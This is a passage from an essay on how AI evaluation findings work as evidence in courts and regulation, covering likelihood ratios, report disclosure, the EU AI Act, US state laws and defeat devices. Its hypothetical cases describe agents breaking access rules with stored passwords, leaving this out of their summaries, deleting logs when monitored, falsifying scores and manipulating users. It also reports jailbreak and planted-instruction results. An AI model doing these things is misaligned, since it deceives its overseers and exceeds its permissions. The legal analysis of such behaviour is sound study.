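This ratio compares only those two explanations. Suppose the hospital argues that the agent was looking for a slot but mistook the calendar for part of the booking system. An agent that made this mistake would also stop once it had the slots, so the drop is about equally probable whether or not the agent recognised the limit. The ratio for that dispute is about 1, and the evaluators need a different test.

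The choice of rival explanation can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. ENFSI warns that the alternative "he has nothing to do with it" may produce the largest likelihood ratio without addressing the real dispute. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by comparing a purposeful agent with one that acts at random when nobody in the case has suggested random behavior.

To avoid this, ENFSI wants experts to set the propositions and assign probabilities to the possible results before they examine anything. In one of its examples, a suspect is said to have kicked in a double-glazed window made of two kinds of glass. The examiner expects to find many fragments of both kinds on his clothes but finds two fragments of one kind. Switching to the easier question of whether those two fragments came from the window would be misleading, because the shortage of glass is itself evidence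 about whether he kicked it. Likewise, if the list of slots had reduced the calendar entries only from 58 to 45, the evaluators should report that the reduction was smaller than they had predicted.

### How uncertain are the 0.8 and the 0.05?

The intervals in the table show that the drop from 29% to 3% is very unlikely to be chance. They do not show whether 0.8 and 0.05 are right, and running the agent another 10,000 times would not help, because these figures describe how agents with different aims generally behave. In this example they are the evaluators' judgement. Other experts could reasonably choose different figures:

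| Probability if it was looking for a slot | Probability under the rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |

Studies of models with planted aims, like Anthropic's, could improve the estimates, but only if they included many models. If researchers trained 20 models to open every calendar and one showed a large drop, the estimated probability of such a drop would be 0.05, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.24. Even if the 0.8 were exactly right, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to about 80.

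ENFSI accepts probabilities that rest on experience, as long as experts express them as numbers and can justify them. It also suggests trying different values to see how much the ratio changes. The Regulator is more cautious. Experts with good, relevant data should give the ratio to two significant figures if it is 10 or more. Those with limited data should give only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times". Those who rely on experience alone should use words instead of a number and say that other experts may disagree.

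For now, AI evaluators should follow the Regulator's rule and leave the figure of 16 out of their conclusion. They should still explain in the body of the report how they reached that number, because the expert in *R v T* was criticised partly for not disclosing his figures. Some statisticians argue that jurors should form their own ratio rather than adopt an expert's, which they can do only if they know what the expert assumed.

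A report that uses a phrase such as "much more probable" should also print the whole scale beside it, because scales differ. In ENFSI's sample table, that phrase means a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, while in the Regulator's it means between 100 and 1,000.

### Why the expert should not supply the starting odds

To turn the ratio into a probability that the agent was looking for a slot, someone has to decide how likely that was before the test. They then multiply those starting odds by the ratio, as in the drug courier example.

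Suppose one juror starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the agent was looking for a slot, perhaps because it wrote that it needed one. Multiplying by 16 gives 4 to 1, or 80%. Another juror starts with odds of 1 to 50, because the logs record the agent opening calendars during unrelated tasks. For that juror, the same test gives 16 to 50, or 24%. In a civil case that depended on this question, the first juror would find that the agent was looking for a slot and the second would not, although both accepted everything the evaluators said.

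An evaluator who reports "an 80% chance" has therefore chosen the starting odds of 1 to 4. That choice depends on logs, witnesses and documents that the trier of fact has to weigh. The agent's words may also be counted twice, if evaluators raise their starting odds because of what the agent wrote and jurors then raise theirs after reading the same words.

The problem is worse in a criminal trial, where any starting probability for a fact that helps prove guilt must be compatible with the presumption of innocence. In *Algorithms on Trial*, Sallavaci asks whether probabilistic reports infringe that presumption. An expert who reports only the strength of the findings at least avoids assuming how likely guilt was before them.

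The Regulator supplies wording to prevent jurors from making this mistake, which evaluators could adapt for the hospital case:

> In our opinion, these results are more probable if the agent opened the calendar to find a free slot than if it opened it for an unrelated reason. This does not mean that the first explanation is more likely to be true, because that also depends on other evidence. Our opinion rests on our judgement of how such agents behave, and other experts may disagree. We did not test whether the agent recognised that it should not open the calendar.

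### "Cannot" and "did not in our tests"

Capability reports need similar care, especially when a system fails a test. The Regulator distinguishes "I found none of the material", which is a fact, from "None of the material was present", which may be false. Similarly, the finding that "the model did not exploit the flaw in our tests" does not establish that "the model cannot exploit the flaw".

An evaluator can sometimes justify "cannot" by pointing to something outside the model. If the computer running an agent has no network connection, the evaluator can say that the agent cannot send an email from that computer. This finding describes the computer, and the agent might well be able to send an email from one with a connection.

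*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria. The most useful one for courts is that developers should report which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose them before running the test.

Their sample text describes a multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. The questions are much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than a novice on them is unlikely to be an expert. A score of 60% or above would be only minor evidence of expert-level ability, because a model might do well on the questions and still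 be little help in a laboratory.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a low score indicates that an ability is absent. In an invented example, a model without the ability has a 0.9 probability of scoring below 60%. If the evaluators use good prompts and tools, a model with the ability might have only a 0.02 probability of scoring that low, which gives a ratio of 45. If they use one careless prompt, that probability might be 0.4, and the ratio falls to about 2. A report therefore has to describe elicitation before a reader can interpret a low score. STREAM also requires developers to say which safeguards were switched on, because a refusal to answer can be mistaken for a lack of ability.

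In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a description of what result would prove its conclusions wrong. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, though they invited the companies to dispute the scores. The reports came out before STREAM, and later ones may be better.

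One of their examples shows how leaving out the test format can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct answer. The test's designers later used a harder version that required models to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. "We found no difference on the single-answer version" was accurate, but "o3 is no better at virology than o1" would have been wrong.

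STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can meet it while describing a poor test or a dangerous model. It also lets developers withhold hazardous details if an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, confirms in the report that it has seen them. That is sensible for a public document, but in a trial the other side's expert would also need to see the details, under a confidentiality order if necessary, because a lawyer can't test a short statement of approval through cross-examination.

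### Overreaching and defensible sentences

The sentences on the left go beyond what the evaluators tested. Most of the examples come from the invented hospital case.

| Overreaching | Defensible |
|---|---|
| "The model cannot exploit this flaw" | "The model did not exploit this flaw in 200 attempts with the prompts and tools listed below" |
| "The agent breaks access rules 29% of the time" | "The agent opened the staff calendar in 58 of 200 reruns of this task. We did not test other tasks" |
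| "The agent broke into the calendar" | "The agent opened the calendar with a password stored in its settings" |
| "The agent concealed what it had done" | "The agent's summary did not mention the calendar. We did not test why" |
| "The results are consistent with deliberate misconduct" | "The results are about equally probable whether or not the agent recognised the limit, so they do not help to decide that question" |
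| "There is an 80% chance that the agent was looking for a slot" | "The results are more probable if the agent was looking for a slot than if it opened the calendar for an unrelated reason" |
| "The hospital knew this would happen" | "We sent the hospital a report describing this behaviour on 12 January" |

"Consistent with" is especially suspect and has the same fault as "could have made". The Regulator advises experts to avoid it when they have only one side's account, because the findings may fit the other side's account equally well.

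The defensible versions are longer, and lawyers will want to shorten them. A lawyer can easily quote a conclusion without its appendix, so evaluators should put a finding's most important limit in the same sentence or the next one. Evaluators can also be too cautious. If the results strongly favour one explanation, a report that lists every possibility without comparing them is as unhelpful as the phrase "could have made".

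### What a report must disclose

A reader should be able to work out what the evaluators tested, repeat the test if the system still exists, and see who could have influenced the result. *Frontier Lag* includes a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for the first of these purposes. Together with STREAM and the forensic guidance, it suggests that a report for a court should disclose:

- the exact model version, its instructions, tools and safeguards, and any differences from the system in the dispute;
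- the question the evaluators were asked, the explanations they compared, and the scores or results they said in advance would count for or against each;
- the prompts, tools, time and extra training they used for elicitation;
- the number of runs, including those they abandoned or left out, and why;
- how they graded the results, and how often an AI grader agreed with human experts;
- the data or experience behind each probability, and how far other experts might disagree;
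- which records, models and staff they asked to see but could not, and who selected the records they received;
- who employed and paid them, including free or discounted use of the model;
- who made the final decisions about design, analysis and publication, and whether the developer could comment on, edit, delay or block the report.

In English criminal cases, experts must already tell the court about anything that might undermine their reliability or impartiality, so they must disclose who funded and controlled the evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also calls on researchers to declare support in kind, such as access to a company's models, and to flag any support from a company whose product they are testing. Access matters because it can be worth more than a fee, as with the free credits that OpenAI gave METR.

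*IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven AI systems for businesses, contains an example of a frank conflict-of-interest statement. All its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells competing systems. They declare this, report that their employer paid the $245.99 cost of running the tests, and say that no vendor gave them free access or saw the results before publication. The statement lets readers judge the conflict of interest but does not remove it. They also acknowledge that readers can't check the test questions, which are private.

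Letting a developer comment on a report can correct mistakes. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies and considered the objections, but made the final decisions themselves. A right to edit is more dangerous because the developer can remove a finding it dislikes, and the reader may never know. An evaluator who accepts even a limited right to edit, as METR did at OpenAI, should quote the condition in the report, mark every deletion, and keep the original so that a judge can compare the two versions.

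## How do regulators use evaluation findings, and do they need a finding of intent?

Regulators use AI evaluations mainly to judge what a model might do next, and most of their rules do not require proof of intent. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company's intent or negligence matters mainly when regulators consider a fine. New laws in California, New York and Illinois come closer to requiring a judgment about the model's own aims, because developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls.

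### How an agency differs from a court

A trial court usually decides what happened in the past. An agency often has to decide whether something will go wrong, and may have to act before anyone can prove it. Suppose a month's delay in releasing a model would cost $20 million and would prevent a possible loss of $1 billion. An agency that wanted only to keep the expected cost down would order the delay if the probability p of the loss satisfied:

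p × $1 billion > $20 million

The delay is therefore worthwhile if p is above 2%. A 5% chance of this loss would easily justify it, even though no civil court would hold a company liable on a 5% chance that it had caused harm. Evaluation findings too weak to prove that a model hides its abilities can still justify testing it for longer.

Agencies can also consider evidence that a jury might never hear. In formal hearings, the US Administrative Procedure Act lets federal agencies receive "any oral or documentary evidence", although they should exclude irrelevant or repetitive material. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert testified at a Social Security hearing about how many jobs a former carpenter could still do. She relied partly on her own surveys, which she refused to hand over because they contained confidential information about her clients. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that her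 refusal did not automatically prevent her testimony from being "substantial evidence", the support an agency needs for its findings of fact. An AI evaluator who refused to disclose the prompts used in a test would have far more trouble in federal court, where Rule 702 governs expert testimony.

An agency has to give reasons that a court can review. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside an agency's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, partly because the agency had not explained why it did not require airbags alone. An agency that banned a model because of its test results would likewise have to explain why a filter would not be enough. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still defer to an agency's prediction that a model is dangerous, but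 not to its view of what "deceptive" means in an Act of Congress.

Policymakers have even more freedom in using evidence than agencies that decide individual cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends using predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as well as evidence of harms that have already happened. It acknowledges that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science, and treats this as a reason to consider many kinds of evidence. This approach is sensible for writing a law that applies to every developer, but a fine against one company needs stronger evidence.

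A regulator may therefore ask an evaluator a question that no judge would allow in front of a jury, such as "Is this model safe enough to release?" Officials are less likely than jurors to simply adopt the expert's opinion, because their staff can spend weeks examining the answer and they have to defend their decision in writing. But how much risk the public should accept is still a value judgement, which the evaluator should leave to the officials. The evaluator should report how likely the harm is, under what conditions and with what uncertainty.

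### What the EU asks developers to test

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find.

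Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer has complied when the developer's documents do not show this. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Private claimants may not have this access. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

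None of these steps requires a finding that anyone intended harm. Intent matters when the Commission considers a fine, because Article 101 applies to developers that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". Negligence is enough, and the fault must be the company's, so a developer could not escape a fine by proving that its model had no aims of its own.

The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, covers the model's behaviour in more detail. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model's capabilities and propensities, explains how the developer wants the model to behave, and justifies the decision to release it. It also includes test results with random samples of the model's answers, so officials can check whether the developer's summary is fair.

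The Code lists propensities that developers should consider when they look for risks. They include a tendency to deceive, resistance to having goals changed, and "lawlessness", which the Code defines as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. This definition avoids most of the difficulty of deciding whether a machine has intent. In the server case, evaluators could count how often the agent used another firm's password after reading a notice that forbade it, without deciding whether it "knew" that it was breaking the law. Somebody would still have to decide how much regard for the law is reasonable.

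A regulator that relies on developers' promises also needs those promises to be specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to say that a company broke a promise. The criteria came partly from aviation and nuclear power, so low scores are unsurprising in such a young industry. The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, but a regulator would have to enforce the written policies.

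### Manipulation with an "objective" or an "effect"

One of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

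The word "effect" matters most when nobody wanted the manipulation. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep users talking, and the chatbot learns that lonely users talk longer if it tells them their friends dislike them. No company email mentions this. A regulator could not easily show that the company had the objective of distorting anyone's behaviour, but could try to show that the chatbot had that effect.

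A company might argue that the technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this includes techniques that objectively aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines people's free choice. An intent evaluation could help show such an aim. If the chatbot criticised a user's friends mainly when the user was about to leave, and stopped once the user had promised to stay, the criticism would look like a means of keeping the user from leaving.

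Showing an effect on users requires different evidence. Tests with simulated users show what the chatbot tends to write, but not whether it changed a real person's decision. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that a chatbot can do harm over months through conversations that each seem insignificant, and that the Act is unlikely to prevent this. He also points out that researchers disagree about what manipulation is. His objection about gradual harm is strong in practice because most evaluations last minutes, and a ban on an effect helps a regulator only if someone can measure that effect.

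Proving an objective may not be enough either, because the ban, on its face, still requires the distortion to lead people to a different decision. Intent remains relevant when authorities set a fine, since the Act requires them to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

### "Deceptive techniques" in American state law

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires developers of "frontier" models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most types of incident involve death, injury or very large losses, but one requires no harm. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" and this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

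The Act does not define "deceptive techniques", and "to subvert" is ambiguous. It most naturally describes an aim, since we would not normally say that a broken smoke alarm uses deceptive techniques to subvert fire safety. On this reading, the developer has to decide whether its model was trying to get around the controls. On a broader reading, misleading behaviour counts if it weakens the controls, whatever its cause. This fits the purpose of the law, because a model that hides its actions through a quirk of training may be just as dangerous as one that does so on purpose. But it would make the word "deceptive" nearly redundant, so a court would probably expect some evidence of functional intent.

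Evaluators could provide that evidence. Suppose an agent deleted part of its activity log, and the developer blamed a faulty clean-up routine. Suppose also that in reruns, the agent deletes the same entries in 60 of 200 runs when a monitoring program reads the log, but in 3 of 200 when the agent is told in its instructions that nothing reads it. A faulty routine should delete the entries about equally often in both versions, so the difference suggests that the agent was hiding its actions from the monitor.

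These reruns would not be reportable incidents, because the Act excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is useful because a developer can test for deception without having to file an emergency report each time it finds some. A large developer, which the Act defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million, must still publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a model.

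The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skills, and some falsified their records to fool the program that scored them. The exception probably would not cover that falsification. It would be harder to decide whether a scoring program is part of the developer's "monitoring", and whether the small falsifications that METR found showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

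New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same clause on deceptive techniques. The three laws differ more in what happens next.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
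| Time allowed for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the time starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that it happened, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

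The trigger for reporting matters when whether an event counts as an incident depends on the model's aim. A developer in California could argue that it had not "discovered" any deception because its engineers were still debating whether the deleted entries were a mistake. In New York or Illinois, the same developer would have to report once it had facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, even if its researchers still disagreed about the model's intent.

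### Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

All three laws also define "catastrophic risk" partly by comparing models with people. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. One way a model can contribute to such harm is by engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

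A cyberattack counts without this comparison to a human. The four crimes, however, have mental elements, and the laws do not specify the imaginary human's state of mind. Suppose a company lets an agent manage its cash, and the agent sends $1.2 billion to outside accounts. The agent had permission to make payments, so it did not hack anything. A human who made the same transfers to keep the money would be a thief, but one who made them after confusing two lists of account numbers would not.

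A court could read the comparison in several ways:

- **Look only at the conduct.** This is simple, but it would turn every fatal accident into murder, because the mental element is what separates the two.
- **Use the model's functional intent.** Evaluators would rerun the task to see whether the agent was aiming to move the money out of the company. This takes the crimes' definitions seriously, but requires the court to treat a pattern of behaviour as a guilty mind.
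- **Ask what jurors would infer about a human who did the same thing.** Nobody has to describe the model's mind, but the inference may be wrong. We assume that a person who moves money to a private account wants to spend it, while an agent may have followed an instruction that someone hid in an invoice.

The last reading fits the words best, because they are about a human. A court that adopted it should still let evaluators correct a misleading inference, for instance by showing that the agent made the payments only when the hidden instruction was present.

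New York's original Act was more explicit. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the imaginary human's crime had to be one that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". A reader commenting on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a LessWrong discussion of the bill, thought this wording rejected the argument that an AI system cannot meet such a test because it has no mental states. The amended Act replaces the phrase with a list of the four crimes, but these still have mental elements. Their definitions also vary between states. Assault in New York generally requires an injury, while in California an attempt to injure someone can be enough, so identical wording may cover different conduct.

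The answer will rarely matter. The definition mainly identifies risks for developers to plan for, and a developer can plan for the loss of $1.2 billion without deciding whether it would be theft. After a disaster, other parts of the definition may apply. For example, developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, regardless of the model's aims. The mental element could decide the outcome in a case like the cash agent's, where the loss is enormous but nobody is hurt and nothing is hacked. Even then, the state might argue that the agent had evaded its user's control, which is a separate part of the definition.

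### Who decides?

The developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies for reporting. It has the logs, and on California's reporting form it must give "the reasons the incident qualifies". The company with the most to lose from the answer therefore has to judge what the model was doing. A cautious company can report the facts and explain that they may amount to deception, which is safer than waiting until it is sure.

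State officials then review the report, but their conclusions are not final. In California, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, by suing a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In court, a judge would interpret "deceptive techniques" and the trier of fact would decide whether the model's behaviour fitted that description. The ordinary rules on expert evidence would apply again, so an evaluator who gave officials a broad opinion about risk might have to give the court a much narrower one.

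An honest mistake would not always protect a developer. California's good-faith exception covers false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not unreported incidents. A developer might still argue that it could not "discover" an incident it sincerely believed was a software fault.

Defining terms clearly in advance would help more than arguing about them after an incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. The department could use it to list examples of deceptive techniques, such as altering logs or giving monitors false information, and to explain whether the developer needs evidence of the model's aim.

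New York also lets large developers argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might try to describe its own model's unexpected behaviour as such a factor, though the argument may not succeed. AB 316 would restrict that argument in a Californian damages claim.

### What Illinois asks of auditors

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law built on the same template. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which no other state requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

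Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents at its offices, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder for the auditor to defend the findings later.

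The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on safety frameworks, explain any material departures from it, and assess the developer's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is dangerous or what its aim was. In the deleted-log example, an auditor might check whether the company followed its own procedure for suspected deception. The auditor could therefore find that a company complied fully even though its model was deceiving it, if the company followed weak procedures.

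"Substantially complied" is a legal conclusion, and an American judge would probably not let an expert say it to a jury. The phrase makes sense in an audit because the regulator reading it can ask how the auditor interpreted the law and can disagree. If the Attorney General later sued, the state's lawyers would do better to have the auditor testify about what was missing from the company's records.

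### Defeat devices

Car emissions law dealt with machines that behave differently in tests long before evaluation awareness became a concern in AI. A US regulation defines a defeat device as a design feature that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. Exceptions apply if, for example, the test already substantially covers those conditions or the feature is needed to protect the vehicle from damage or accident. EU law uses a similar definition. The feature must adjust the controls in response to something it senses, such as temperature or speed, but nobody has to prove that an engineer meant to cheat.

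Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case. Researchers at West Virginia University drove two of them on ordinary roads and found nitrogen oxide emissions many times the legal limit, although the cars passed in the laboratory. That difference was enough to start an investigation, and the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the cause in September 2015. The cars' software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signals to recognise an official test.

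The definition also covers less sinister designs. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered software that fully controlled emissions only between 15°C and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Europeans often drive in colder weather and on higher roads, so the court held that the software was a defeat device. A manufacturer could still try to justify such a device as necessary to protect the engine, but not if the device had to operate for most of the year.

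A similar rule for AI could compare a model's behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour in matched tasks that look like ordinary use. Suppose an agent breaks an access rule in 8 of 400 recognisable tests (2%) and in 48 of 400 realistic tasks (12%). The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.018

The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6.5 to 13.5. A regulator could set a maximum gap and require the developer to justify anything larger. The investigator would not have to decide whether the agent was hiding its behaviour, the developer had trained it too narrowly on the tests, or the realistic tasks were harder.

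Ignoring the reason makes the rule easier to enforce, but the reason affects what to do next. A developer can fix narrow training with more varied examples, but if an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, those examples may teach it to detect tests better. The reason also affects blame. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to crimes including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and some employees went to prison. Prosecutors needed evidence of what people knew and planned, which the emissions figures alone could not provide.

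The comparison with cars also has technical limits. Regulators know roughly how people drive, but nobody can list the normal uses of a general-purpose model. A capable model may also recognise a realistic task as a test, and the gap between its behaviour in tests and in use would then look smaller than it is. A model that breaks rules equally often in both would have no gap, so a rule about the gap can only supplement an ordinary limit on bad behaviour.

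### Official evaluations and inquiries

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published a report comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

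These propensity findings are useful to a department choosing which model to buy. They do not show that DeepSeek meant its models to be unsafe, since weak safety training would produce the same figures. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives more often than the American models did. This might reflect a deliberate choice, Chinese legal requirements or the training data, and the test could not distinguish between these explanations. A buyer may not care which is right, but an official who wanted to accuse the company of deliberately spreading propaganda would need other evidence. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI companies to beat foreign competitors, which is a reason to seek independent replication. Researchers can attempt this because DeepSeek has released the models' weights.

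In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

A wider FTC investigation, covering several AI companies, followed in 2026. An FTC official confirmed it, Reuters reported on 30 September in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so it should not be treated as a response to the attack. The attack did prompt a Senate inquiry, which Senator Josh Hawley opened in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face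 breach* (2026). Senators can consider any evidence they like and do not have to decide whether anyone broke the law, so they could use METR's findings on the agents' motives without settling whether those motives count as intent.

The FTC would have to assess such findings under its own law, which lets it treat a company's claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important, even if the company believed it. Suppose a developer advertised that its agents "never exceed their permissions", but its own tests showed that they did in 3% of runs. The test results would be strong evidence that the claim was false, and the FTC would not have to prove what the agents or the managers intended. What the company knew can still affect the penalty. For example, to obtain civil penalties from a company that broke one of its consumer protection rules, the FTC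 must show that the company knew, or that the circumstances implied it knew, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. The FTC would then need to find out who had read the test results before the advertisement appeared.
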